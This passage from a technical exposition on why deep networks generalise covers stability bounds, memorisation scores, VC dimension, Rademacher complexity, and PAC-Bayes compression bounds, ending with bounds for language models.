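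### Why uniform stability ignores the labels

Even with a better step size, uniform stability could not explain generalisation in the unregularised Inception network. It is a worst case over all datasets, so the random-label experiment shows that it must be at least about 0.9 for this network, whatever labels the network is trained on.

The theorems above remain correct, but they don't give a small bound for any procedure that can fit random labels, and that includes the procedures people use in practice.

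This argument does not apply to stability averaged over the data, because its value can depend on the labels. Kuzborskij and Lampert (2017), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved bounds using this kind of stability. For non-convex losses, their bound has much the same form as the one above, but a smaller number can replace β, the worst curvature anywhere. This number depends on the average curvature of the loss at the starting weights, the risk there and the noise in the gradients. If training starts in a flat region with low risk, the gradients are small and the weights move little, so one example makes little difference.

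They compared the two bounds on a small convolutional network with 18,000 weights, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. Their bound was roughly ten times tighter, and tighter still when training started from partly trained weights. The comparison is only an illustration, because the theorem requires c to be at most 1/β, which is about 0.0006 by their estimate of β, and the experiment used 0.001. The theorem also keeps the 1/t steps and allows at most one pass through the data.

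This bound probably would not separate true labels from random ones either. A network with random initial weights does no better than guessing on either kind of label, so the starting risk is about the same in both Inception runs. One version of the bound also contains the trained network's risk, which does differ between the runs, but that risk is what the bound is supposed to predict. The starting risk is more informative for pre-trained networks, and Kuzborskij and Lampert suggest using their bound to choose which of several to start from.

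Later work uses more information from the training run. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) bounds how much a test prediction changes when one training example is changed and the network is retrained from the same initial weights. The bound is the sum of two terms, the effect of that example's gradient at the start of training and the change in how training gradients carry over to test predictions. Both can be computed for a particular run, so they can depend on the labels. The first term excludes any part of the gradient that doesn't carry over to test predictions, which suggests how a network might fit noise without harming its other predictions. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) applies data-dependent stability to networks that fit the data with the smallest possible weights.

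### Measured distance between two training runs

The bounds cover the worst case at every step, so real networks may be far more stable than the bounds guarantee. Hardt and colleagues tested this by training pairs of networks with the same random seed on datasets that differed in one example. They recorded the distance between the two networks' weights every 100 updates. The networks were AlexNet on ImageNet, smaller convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and a recurrent language model trained on 929,000 words of English text.

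The distance between the two networks grew more slowly than the number of steps, even where the theory allowed exponential growth. With AlexNet, the networks drifted apart considerably faster when the differing image came at the start of each pass than at the end, which fits the part of the proof about encountering that image late. On CIFAR-10, halving the step size roughly halved the generalisation gap, as the convex bound would predict. AlexNet's size affected the gap much less than the step size did.

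Hardt and colleagues also found that the distance between the weights and the generalisation gap often rose together. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both tend to rise as training goes on, as would many unrelated quantities. Comparing true and random labels would be a harder test, but these experiments used only the original labels. Distance between weights is also a stricter measure than necessary, since two networks can have quite different weights and make the same predictions.

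*Stabilizing black-box algorithms through task-oriented randomization* (2026) measures how much a model's output changes when one training example is deleted. For a neural network trained with a randomised procedure, the change was between 0.01 and 0.13. Logistic regression was less stable on average, even though its loss is convex, which makes stability easier to prove.

### Examples that matter a great deal

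An average can hide large differences between examples. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated the effect of each training example separately. They define the memorisation score of example i as

mem(i) = P[ A(S) labels xᵢ correctly ] − P[ A(S without example i) labels xᵢ correctly ]

where the probabilities are over the random choices made in training. A score near 0 means that the network would have got the example right anyway, and a score near 1 means that it gets the example right only by having trained on it.

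Computing this directly for a dataset of 50,000 images would take millions of training runs, because each image would need its own set of runs that leave it out. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data. Each image is then missing from the training data of about 30% of the networks, so the same networks can be used for every image. They trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, using 50-layer ResNets for ImageNet and CIFAR-100.

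On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a score of at least 0.3. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 images had a score of at least 0.25. Low-scoring images were typical of their class, while high-scoring ones were a mixture of unusual views, ambiguous pictures and labelling errors.

The scores also connect with average stability. The average of mem(i) over all the training images is a network's accuracy on images it trained on minus its accuracy on images left out, which is the generalisation gap. The CIFAR-100 networks got 72.3% of the test images right, so if they fitted nearly all of their training images, the average score must be about 0.28. The gap is therefore spread very unevenly across images, since the network would have got many right without training on them and got others right only by memorising them.

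Feldman and Zhang then looked for training images that affect the network's answers on test images. They searched for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a score of at least 0.25 and including it in training raised the chance of a correct answer on the test image by at least 15 percentage points.

| Dataset | Pairs | Test images affected | Share of the test set | Affected by one training image only |
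|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Most pairs looked alike. Effects above 40 points almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which are common in CIFAR-100, but more than 80% of the effects were below 40 points.

To test whether the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs matter, Feldman and Zhang trained 100 networks with them and 100 without. These images make up at most 2% of the training set. Removing them lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 affected test images, accuracy fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop. These training images therefore help almost only with the few test images that resemble them.

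### Whether fitting rare examples contradicts stability

Memorising individual training images contradicts uniform stability. If an image has a memorisation score near 1, removing it from the training set changes the network's expected error on it by nearly 1, so the uniform stability constant under the zero-one loss must be close to 1. Such images exist in ImageNet with its original labels. Deep networks therefore fail to be uniformly stable on ordinary data, not only on data with random labels.

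Memorisation doesn't contradict average stability, although each memorised example adds to the gap. A larger gap need not mean a higher risk, which is what matters in practice. Suppose a network memorises one mislabelled photograph and its other predictions stay the same. Its empirical risk falls by 1/n, its gap rises by 1/n, and its risk is unchanged. If the photograph is instead a correctly labelled picture of a bee from an unusual angle, the network may also get similar pictures right, which would lower its risk.

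In 2019 Feldman proposed what he and Zhang call the long tail theory. Natural data contain many rare kinds of example, and a training set may hold only one of each. From a single example, an algorithm cannot tell a rare kind from a labelling error, so it has to fit both to do well on the rare kinds. It ends up with a large generalisation gap and a low risk. Unlike the bounds in this section, the theory explains why fitting the last few per cent of the training data can lower the risk.

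The effect is real but limited. Removing the 32% of ImageNet training images with the highest scores lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for the same number of images chosen at random. Most of the network's accuracy comes from patterns that many images share. Large effects on other images are also extremely rare, as only 1,641 of about 64 million pairs of a training and a test image from the same class passed the two thresholds. Removing a training example can therefore greatly change how a deep network classifies that example while hardly changing its predictions on others.

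Some methods force an algorithm to be stable. Bagging trains many models on random subsamples and averages their outputs, and *Algorithmic stability via ensembling* (Barber, 2026) describes how this guarantees low sensitivity to deleting a small amount of data. Differential privacy, a formal limit on what a model may reveal about any one training example, restricts memorisation directly. According to Feldman and Zhang, limits on memorisation reduce accuracy, especially for groups that are under-represented in the data.

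### Measurements on language models

Researchers use a similar leave-out score, called counterfactual memorisation, for language models. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) defines a text's score as the average accuracy on that text of models trained with it, minus the average accuracy of models trained without it. *TRAP* (2026) explains that this is the cleanest comparison available because both groups of models train on the same kind of data, so whatever they could learn about the text from other texts cancels out.

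Estimating these averages again takes a lot of computation because it requires many trained models. *TRAP* shows that a single pair of models can replace them if each trains on a different random half of the data. The resulting estimate is correct on average but noisy for any one text. Perhaps for this reason, recent measurements tend to come from fine-tuning or small experiments, and they provide little evidence about how sensitive the largest models are to one document among billions.

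The choice of baseline affects when a string counts as memorised. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) trained models with one string left out and tracked the loss on that string. The study counts a string as memorised only once its training loss falls below the lowest loss it reaches when left out. By this stricter standard, memorisation starts later in training, because part of the early drop in loss comes from learning the language.

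Sensitivity also varies with the language of the text. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) compared the loss on texts that models had and had not trained on, in several European languages. After 30 passes over the training data, the losses for the two groups were furthest apart in English and overlapped most in French. Differences in dataset balance did not account for this.

*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that longer training increases memorisation in image-generating models, as the SGD bounds suggest. It also finds that the loss on held-out data alone does not reveal this memorisation. This is consistent with the identity at the start of this section, where the loss on new examples is only one of the two terms.

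Repeated text causes a further problem for all leave-out scores. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-Neo, an open language model with 1.3 billion weights, on questions and answers, and estimated the effect of every training text on every prediction. If a text has a near-duplicate in the training set, leaving out one copy may change little, because the model still learns from the other. The text then gets a low memorisation score even if the model has memorised it. A model can therefore look stable to the removal of single examples because its training set contains near-duplicates, and it may do worse on new text without them than we would expect from the score.

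## Capacity: how limits on what a model class can fit bound the gap

Capacity bounds depend only on which models the training algorithm could return, whereas stability bounds depend on the algorithm itself. If the class of possible models is limited enough, then for most training samples every model in it has nearly the same error rate on the sample as on new data, so the gap is small whichever model the algorithm returns.

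### Counting the models

Take a finite class F of |F| models, fixed before anyone sees the data, and a loss between 0 and 1. For any single model f, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P( R(f) − R_S(f) > t ) ≤ e^(−2nt²)

Training could pick any model in F, so we need the probability that at least one of them has a gap above t. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities, which here is |F| · e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in F satisfies

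R(f) − R_S(f) ≤ √( (ln|F| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

This is the simplest case of uniform convergence. The guarantee holds for every model in the class, so it holds for whichever one the algorithm returns, even though the algorithm uses the data to choose it. Telgarsky (2021), in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, calls this a brute-force approach because it may control much more than necessary. A single model in F with a large gap can make the bound loose even if training would never return that model, and some critics argue that this makes the approach unworkable for certain deep networks.

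The bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm. In the earlier example of a million coin-tossing rules and twenty images, the bound with δ = 5% is 0.65, and the luckiest rule had a gap of 0.5. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 840 images. With a million times as many rules, the same bound would take about 1,530.

A deep network is a far larger class. At 32 bits each, the 1.65 million weights of the small Inception network take up 52.8 million bits, so the class has at most 2 to the power of 52.8 million members, and ln|F| is about 36.6 million. (Information measured with natural logarithms comes in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.) With 50,000 training images, the bound is

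√( 36,600,000 / 100,000 ) ≈ 19

The bound is vacuous because a gap between two error rates cannot exceed 1, and the measured gap was only 0.14. Storing the weights less precisely doesn't make the bound useful, since even with one bit per weight it would be 3.4. Accounting for the many weight settings that give the same function doesn't help much either. For instance, we can reorder the units in the network with one hidden layer of 512 units in 512! ways without changing any output, but this removes only about 2,700 of its 26.8 million nats.

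Certifying a gap of 0.1 with 50,000 images would require ln|F| to be at most about 1,000 nats, which is 180 bytes, or 45 weights of 32 bits each. Certifying the same gap for the full network would take 1.8 billion images. But this calculation counts every bit of every weight, and some trained networks can be compressed to a small fraction of their size, which leads to much better bounds.

### Counting labellings: the VC dimension

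If the weights are real numbers, the class is infinite and the bound above gives no limit on the gap. Vapnik and Chervonenkis avoided this problem by counting labellings instead of models. Even an infinite class can produce at most 2ⁿ labellings of n inputs when there are two possible labels. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if it produces every possible labelling of that set, and its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters.

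A straight line in the plane can classify points by labelling those on one side +1 and those on the other side −1. Lines can produce all eight labellings of any three points that are not in a row. For any four points, at least one labelling is impossible. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from all three. If the points form a convex quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other, because the diagonals cross. If three of the points are in a row, no line separates the middle one from the outer two. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore 3, and that of flat boundaries in d dimensions is d + 1.

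Once n exceeds the VC dimension V, the number of labellings grows far more slowly than 2ⁿ. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, it is at most (en/V)^V. On 100 points, lines can produce at most about 744,000 of the more than 10³⁰ possible labellings.

We cannot simply put this number into the union bound, because the risk depends on inputs outside the sample. The proof therefore introduces a second, imaginary sample of n examples, often called a ghost sample. If some model's risk is well above its empirical risk, that model will usually also make more errors on the ghost sample than on the training sample. Only 2n inputs now matter, and the class can label them in a limited number of ways. Since all the examples come from the same source, we may toss a coin for each training example to decide whether to swap it with its counterpart in the ghost sample. For any one labelling, such random swaps rarely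 leave many more errors on one side than on the other, and the union bound over the labellings completes the argument. Up to constants, Hardt and Recht give the result as

R(f) − R_S(f) ≤ √( (V · ln n + ln(1/δ)) / n )

for every f in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ. For lines and 10,000 points, this is about 0.055.

The VC dimension often grows with the number of weights, but the two can differ enormously. The rule that labels a number x by the sign of sin(θx) has a single adjustable weight θ and an infinite VC dimension. ReLU networks are better behaved. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension of any such network with W weights and L layers lies between

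c · WL · log(W/L) and C · WL · log W

where c and C are constants. For realistic networks the two limits agree up to a constant factor.

The VC dimension can exceed the number of weights, W, because one real number can store many labels. The proof of the lower bound uses a network that stores labels in the binary digits of its weights. One layer selects a weight, and the remaining layers read its digits, several at a time. A deeper network can read more digits, so the VC dimension rises with depth. In networks whose units output only 0 or 1, the VC dimension is of order W log W regardless of depth. Bartlett and colleagues also found that weights near the input can add more to the VC dimension than weights near the output.

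Theorists still use limits of this kind to study what networks can represent. For example, *Neural Networks With Dense Computational Graphs Are Not Universal Approximators* (2026) uses an older upper limit, which grows as W², to prove that certain ReLU networks cannot approximate every slowly varying function of many inputs.

These limits on VC dimension do little to explain generalisation in networks like Inception. The lower limit comes from a network designed for the purpose, so it doesn't tell us the VC dimension of any particular architecture, but the random-label experiment suggests a rough figure. If a class can produce more than half of all two-class labellings of 50,000 images, a sharper form of the Sauer–Shelah lemma implies that its VC dimension is at least 25,000. Inception fitted random labels with ten classes, and Zhang and colleagues report the same with two. Because the labels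 were random, the network can probably fit most two-class labellings. With V = 25,000, the formula above gives a vacuous bound of 2.3.

### Fitting random signs: Rademacher complexity

The VC dimension is a worst case over all possible inputs. Rademacher complexity instead measures what a class can do on the inputs in the sample. Draw a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability, for each input, and find the model whose outputs agree best with the signs. Averaged over the draws, this agreement is

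Rad(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

The signs do the same job as the coin tosses that swapped examples in the previous proof. For models that output +1 or −1, and with the zero-one loss, the proof gives

R(f) − R_S(f) ≤ Rad(F) + 3 · √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

for every f in F, with probability at least 1 − δ.

A class with only one model has complexity 0, since its fixed outputs agree with random signs no better than chance. A class with only the two constant models has a complexity of about 0.0036 on 50,000 inputs. A class that can produce every sign pattern has a complexity of 1.

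A model that gets a share e of the random signs wrong has an agreement of (1 − e) − e, or 1 − 2e. Rademacher complexity is therefore 1 minus twice the lowest error rate that the class can reach on random labels, averaged over the labels. If the best model still gets 45% of random labels wrong, the complexity is 0.1. If it gets none wrong, the complexity is 1 and the bound is vacuous. An estimate from training can only be too low, because SGD may miss a better fit. In the random-label experiment, SGD fitted the labels almost perfectly, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the complexity must be close to 1 for many of the networks they tested.

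Using the actual inputs makes the bound more realistic for many simpler models. But the definition leaves out the true labels, so this complexity is the same for both Inception runs and cannot explain why their gaps differ.

### The size of the weights instead of their number

A class can have any number of weights and still have low capacity if the weights are small. The calculation is short for linear models. Let F contain all the functions ⟨w, x⟩ with ‖w‖ ≤ B, on inputs of length at most D. For given signs, the best w points in the direction of Σ σᵢxᵢ, so the agreement is B · ‖Σ σᵢxᵢ‖ / n. When we average the squared length of this sum over the signs, the products of different inputs cancel and only Σ ‖xᵢ‖² remains, which is at most nD². Hence

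Rad(F) ≤ BD / √n

This bound does not depend on the number of weights. With B = 1/γ, it equals D/(γ√n), the earlier guarantee for linear models. Telgarsky notes that the estimate of Rad(F) is tight up to constants.

The limit on ‖w‖ matters because the loss depends on the size of the score as well as its sign. Halving w changes none of the predicted labels, but it can change the loss. The hinge loss, for example, is zero only if y⟨w, x⟩ is at least 1. Suppose that F can produce every labelling of n points with y⟨w, x⟩ at least 1 on each point. Then for every choice of signs σᵢ, some w in F gives Σ σᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ ≥ n, and so B · ‖Σ σᵢxᵢ‖ ≥ n. But for at least one choice of signs, ‖Σ σᵢxᵢ‖ is no more than its root-mean-square value, D√n. So n ≤ BD√n, which means n ≤ B²D². For B = 10 and D = 1, that is 100 points, even if the inputs have a million coordinates. With γ = 1/B, the bound B²D² equals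 D²/γ², the perceptron's limit on mistakes.

The largest number of points that a class can shatter with scores of a given size is called its fat-shattering dimension. (The full definition allows a different threshold for each point.) Peter Bartlett used it to extend the argument to neural networks. Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, considered networks with two layers of sigmoid units, which squash their input smoothly into a fixed range. If the absolute values of the weights into each unit add up to at most A, and each input has d coordinates, the risk is at most an estimate based on the training error plus

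A³ · √( (log d) / n )

leaving out constants and some logarithms. The estimate counts training examples that the network gets wrong or gets right only by a small score. The number of hidden units doesn't appear, so the result covers networks with far more weights than training examples. For CIFAR-10, the extra term is about 0.34 if A = 3 and about 12 if A = 10.

The proof works because a large network with small weights is close to a small network. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of a million hidden units, each with values between −1 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to A. We can estimate the sum by picking k units at random, with probabilities proportional to the size of their weights, and averaging. The typical error is at most A/√k. For A = 10, a sample of 400 units gives the output to within about 0.5, however many units the network has. The capacity of the large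 network is therefore not much greater than that of networks with a few hundred units.

Bartlett argued in an earlier conference paper, *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, that this might explain why networks did well with fewer training examples than weights, and that it supported weight decay and early stopping, which keep weights small. Ordinary VC bounds cannot be improved by more than logarithmic factors using only the share of training examples that a model gets wrong. Bartlett's bound avoids this limit by also using the size of the scores.

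The dependence on depth is much less favourable. For ℓ layers, the factor A³ becomes (cA)^(ℓ(ℓ+1)/2), where c is a constant. If cA = 2, the factor is 8 for two layers, 32,768 for five and about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ for ten. The theorem also excludes ReLU networks, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

Later bounds do cover ReLU networks. Telgarsky presents one that Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir proved in 2018. If the squared weights in each of L layers add up to at most B², then

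Rad(F) ≤ B^L · D · (1 + √(2L · ln 2)) / √n

This bound doesn't depend directly on the number of units, but B^L can be very large. A layer that copies 512 non-negative numbers has B = √512, or about 22.6. Three such layers contribute a factor of about 11,600, while √n is only 224 for CIFAR-10. The factor is this large because the bound must also hold for layers with the same B that concentrate all their weight in one direction. Three of those can multiply the size of an input by about 11,600, even if the layers in the trained network don't.

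Small weights are not a reliable sign of good generalisation either. Zhang and colleagues fitted the MNIST digits exactly with a linear method and got a test error of 1.2%, with a weight vector of length about 220. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the length rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%. Preprocessing also changes the inputs, so this doesn't contradict a bound that depends on both B and D, but choosing the model with the shorter weight vector would have selected the worse one.

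### Where capacity is enough

Capacity explains generalisation well when models are small relative to their data. A model with 100 weights of 32 bits, trained on a million examples, has a gap of at most 3.3 percentage points with 95% confidence. This holds for any training algorithm and any source of data, without a stability analysis or a convex loss. For weights of 16 bits, the finite-class bound guarantees a gap of at most 10 percentage points once there are about 550 independent examples per weight. Language models train on more words than they have weights, but the words in a text depend on one another, so we cannot count each one as an independent example.

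Overparameterised networks are at the other extreme. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a uniform convergence bound can be valid for interpolating models and still be numerically loose. The finite-class bound falls with more data but rises with every added weight, whereas larger networks usually generalise at least as well as smaller ones. The bound also misses differences between architectures. It is 19.1 for Inception, whose measured gap on CIFAR-10 was 0.14, and 19.6 for the network with three hidden layers, whose gap was 0.48.

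## Description length and PAC-Bayes: capacity measured on the trained network

The finite-class bound gives every possible setting of Inception's weights the same guarantee, and that guarantee is vacuous. We can do better by giving some models a stronger guarantee than others. Before seeing the data, assign each model f a probability P(f), so that the probabilities add up to at most 1. Learning theorists call P the prior. In the earlier proof, each model had an equal share, δ/|F|, of the allowed probability of failure. Now give model f the share δP(f) instead. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

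R(f) − R_S(f) ≤ √( (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

The penalty ln|F| has become ln(1/P(f)). If all the models have the same probability, the penalty is still ln|F|. Otherwise, models with a high P(f) get a tighter guarantee and the rest get a looser one, however large the class is.

We have to fix the prior before seeing the data. Otherwise we could wait for the trained network, give it probability 1, and incur no penalty. Any prior fixed in advance gives a valid bound. Wilson (2025) points out in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that training need not use the prior, and that a poor choice of prior only makes the bound loose.

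A file format can serve as a prior. If each model f has a file of bits(f) bits, and no model's file is the beginning of another's, then the numbers 2^(−bits(f)) add up to at most 1. We can therefore use them as P(f), and the penalty is bits(f) · ln 2. In *Generalization Theory*, McAllester gives the example of classifiers written in Python with an arbitrarily large standard library, and allows any compression algorithm. A network with a short description then has a small penalty, even though the class contains every possible program.

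For a model that makes no training errors, the earlier zero-error bound is tighter. In its exact form, with δP(f) in place of δ, it is

R(f) ≤ 1 − (δP(f))^(1/n)

For 50,000 training images and a description of 1,000 bytes, the bound is 10.5%. On CIFAR-10, the bound beats guessing only if the description is shorter than about 20.8 kilobytes. Inception's weights take up 6.6 megabytes, so we would have to compress them more than 300-fold.

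With random labels, no such compression is possible. A network that gets every training label right is also a description of those labels, because running it on the images reproduces them. Describing 50,000 random labels with ten classes takes at least 166,000 bits on average, or 20.8 kilobytes. At that length the bound on test error is 90%, the same as the error rate of guessing. True labels follow patterns, so a much shorter description may exist. Unlike VC dimension or Rademacher complexity, description length can therefore be smaller for the Inception run with true labels than for the run with random labels.

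### The PAC-Bayes bound

A network's weights are real numbers, so writing them down exactly would take infinitely many bits. But small changes to the weights usually make little difference to the predictions. PAC-Bayes bounds exploit this by covering a distribution of models instead of a single one.

Let Q be a distribution over models, which we may choose after seeing the data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far it is from the prior P:

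KL(Q‖P) = E[ ln( Q(f) / P(f) ) ], with f drawn from Q

In the form that Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) give in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, McAllester's theorem of 1999 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q satisfies

E[R(f)] ≤ E[R_S(f)] + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1) )

Both averages are over models f drawn from Q. The left-hand side is the risk of a randomised model, which draws a new f from Q for every prediction. The right-hand side contains this model's average error on the n training examples and a penalty for how much Q differs from P.

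If Q puts all its probability on one model f, KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/P(f)), as before. If Q is the prior restricted to a set A of models, the divergence is ln(1/P(A)), so only the total probability of the set matters. For example, a billion equally good models with descriptions of 1,000 bits each have a combined penalty of about 970 bits, because we don't need to specify which one we mean.

For continuous weights, a common choice is to add random noise. Let P be a normal distribution centred on fixed weights w₀, with standard deviation σ in every direction, and let Q be the same distribution centred on the trained weights w. Then

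KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / (2σ²)

The penalty is small if training has not moved the weights far compared with the noise they can tolerate. If we can double σ without raising the training error, the penalty falls to a quarter. This favours flat minima, where the training loss rises only slightly when the weights move.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this kind of noise to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with far more weights than training examples. They trained networks with SGD on a two-class version of the MNIST digits, then ran SGD again from the trained weights to minimise the bound itself, adjusting both the weights and a separate noise level for each weight. The resulting error bounds were between 16% and 22% for a range of architectures.

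Testing on held-out data gave a much better guarantee, of about 3%, but it doesn't explain why the error is low. The PAC-Bayes bound shows that one property of the solution is sufficient for low error, namely that it lies in a large region of weights that nearly all fit the data. Dziugaite and Roy also tried state-of-the-art Rademacher bounds based on the size of the weights, but these were vacuous for networks trained with SGD. According to Wilson, their PAC-Bayes bounds also became vacuous, as they should, when the networks were trained on noisy labels.

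### How to compute a compression bound

The PAC-Bayes bounds of Dziugaite and Roy covered small problems. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) trained networks in the ordinary way, compressed them with standard engineering tools, and used the compressed file size to bound the error. They guaranteed an error rate of at most 96.5% on ImageNet, where random guessing is wrong 99.9% of the time. They called their bounds "far from tight" and estimated that files ten times smaller would make them tight.

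Lotfi and colleagues reached much smaller sizes by planning for compression from the start of training. Their method has six steps.

1. Choose random starting weights w₀ and a random matrix M with far fewer columns than the network has weights. Train only a short vector z, and compute the full weights as w = w₀ + Mz. A random seed fixed in advance generates w₀ and M, so the description doesn't need to include them.
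2. Round each entry of z to one of a few levels, and train the levels together with z.
3. Encode the rounded entries with arithmetic coding, which uses fewer bits for common levels than for rare ones.
4. Count the bits. For d entries and k levels, the total is at most about d·H + k(16 + log₂ d) + 2, where H is the average number of bits per entry. The middle term covers the values of the levels and how often each one occurs.
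5. Measure the error of the rounded network on the training data.
6. Add this error to the penalty. Repeat with other values of d and k and keep the best result, including a few bits in the description to record the choice.

Suppose z has 3,500 entries, with eight levels and an average of 2 bits per entry. The description is then about 7,250 bits, or just over 900 bytes, including a few bits to mark where the file ends. With 50,000 training images, the Hoeffding form of the bound gives a penalty of 22 percentage points. If the rounded network gets 30% of the training images wrong, its risk is at most 52%. A larger d would lower the training error but raise the penalty.

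Using a tighter version of the PAC-Bayes bound, Lotfi and colleagues obtained the following limits on the error, in per cent:

| Dataset | Guessing | Zhou and colleagues | Lotfi and colleagues, prior fixed without data | Lotfi and colleagues, prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90 | 46 | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 90 | 91.6 | 32.8 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 100 | 58.2 | 16.6 |
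| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 100 | 94.6 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | 99.9 | 96.5 | 93.5 | 40.9 |

The bounds in the last column are much tighter, but they explain less about generalisation. For these figures, Lotfi and colleagues trained a network on part of the data, used it to define the prior, and computed the bound on the remaining data. This is valid because the prior doesn't depend on the examples that enter the bound. But the network that defines the prior already generalises, and the bound accounts only for later changes to it. Lotfi and colleagues found that testing that first network on the remaining data gave guarantees at least as good as earlier bounds of this type. They conclude that such bounds explain no more than the prior alone. The relevant figure for explaining generalisation on CIFAR-10 is therefore 58.2%, although Wilson cites 16.6% as evidence that these bounds can be surprisingly tight.

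The fixed-prior bounds are loose, but they improve or worsen with changes that should help or hurt generalisation. Lotfi and colleagues found that the bound got worse when they shuffled the pixels of the CIFAR-10 images and improved when they started from a network trained on other images. On rotated digits, an architecture that treats rotated copies of an image alike got a better bound than one that doesn't. Counting weights doesn't capture such differences between architectures.

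### Bounds for language models

Language models raise two further difficulties. First, their loss has no upper limit. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. This loss is unbounded because p can be arbitrarily close to zero. Second, the tokens in a text are not independent examples.

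In 2024 Sanae Lotfi and others dealt with these difficulties in two papers. *Non-vacuous generalization bounds for large language models* treats whole documents as the independent examples. It bounds the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing, which keeps every predicted probability above a fixed minimum. But a modern language model has hundreds of times more weights than training documents. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) report in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* that a non-vacuous bound of this kind required compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which badly damaged its performance.

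*Unlocking tokens as data points for generalization bounds on larger language models* bounds a more limited quantity, the expected loss when the contexts in the training text stay fixed and the next token in each is drawn afresh. The tokens need not be independent. Each is a new random draw given everything before it, so inequalities for such sequences can replace Hoeffding's, and every token counts as a data point.

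Finzi and colleagues tightened this token-level bound. Let C be the model's description length in nats divided by the number of training tokens, and V the number of different tokens. Leaving out small terms, the expected loss of the compressed model is at most

training loss + C · ln V + s√C + √(2C) + rounding cost

where s measures how much the loss varies from token to token, √(2C) comes from mixing in uniform guesses, and the rounding cost is the increase in training loss caused by compression. In the 2024 version, the main term grew with √C instead of C, which is much larger when C is small.

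The paper's example has 50,000 different tokens, 3 bits per weight and 20 training tokens per weight. Roughly 20 tokens per weight gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation, and models trained at this ratio are called compute-optimal. In this example, C is about 1/9, and the four terms after the training loss add up to about 1.8 nats per token. If the training loss is about 2, the bound guarantees an average loss of at most about 3.8 nats per token, compared with about 10.8 for guessing. A loss of 3.8 is equivalent to choosing among about 45 equally likely tokens, and the training loss of 2 to choosing among about 7.

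Finzi and colleagues then evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, rounding each weight to 4 bits. They left out the largest model because it no longer worked after rounding. The bound improved with model size, much as the training loss did. In larger models, the loss varied less from token to token, and rounding increased it less. The two largest terms, C · ln V and √(2C), stayed about the same, because C is fixed when the numbers of bits and tokens per weight are fixed.

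C should fall as models grow if larger models hold less information per weight. Finzi and colleagues estimated the total information in a model from how the loss fell during training, and found that it grew only about as fast as the square root of the number of weights. But their estimate did not correspond to an actual code, and at the sizes they tested it gave worse bounds than simply rounding the weights.

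Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, give a code for describing a trained network. They train two models together. The teacher learns from real text, and the student learns from text that it generates itself. At each step, the student produces many candidate batches of text using a shared random number generator, and the teacher selects one so that the chosen batch is distributed like the teacher's own output. The student then trains on that batch. Anyone with the student's starting weights and the list of selected numbers can repeat the process and recover the trained student, so this list is a complete description of it. Selecting a batch takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits, regardless of the number of weights, and this is very few if the two models already agree.

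For compute-optimal models, the description took about 1 bit per weight. At 20 tokens per weight, cutting the length from 4 bits per weight to 1 lowers C · ln V from about 1.5 nats per token to 0.4. For models with up to a billion weights, the bounds were tighter than those from an idealised 4-bit rounding that loses no accuracy, and they improved with model size. For a model with 247 million weights that predicts single characters, the bound guaranteed a gap of at most 0.26 nats per character. For comparison, guessing uniformly among the 96 characters would give a loss of 4.6 nats.

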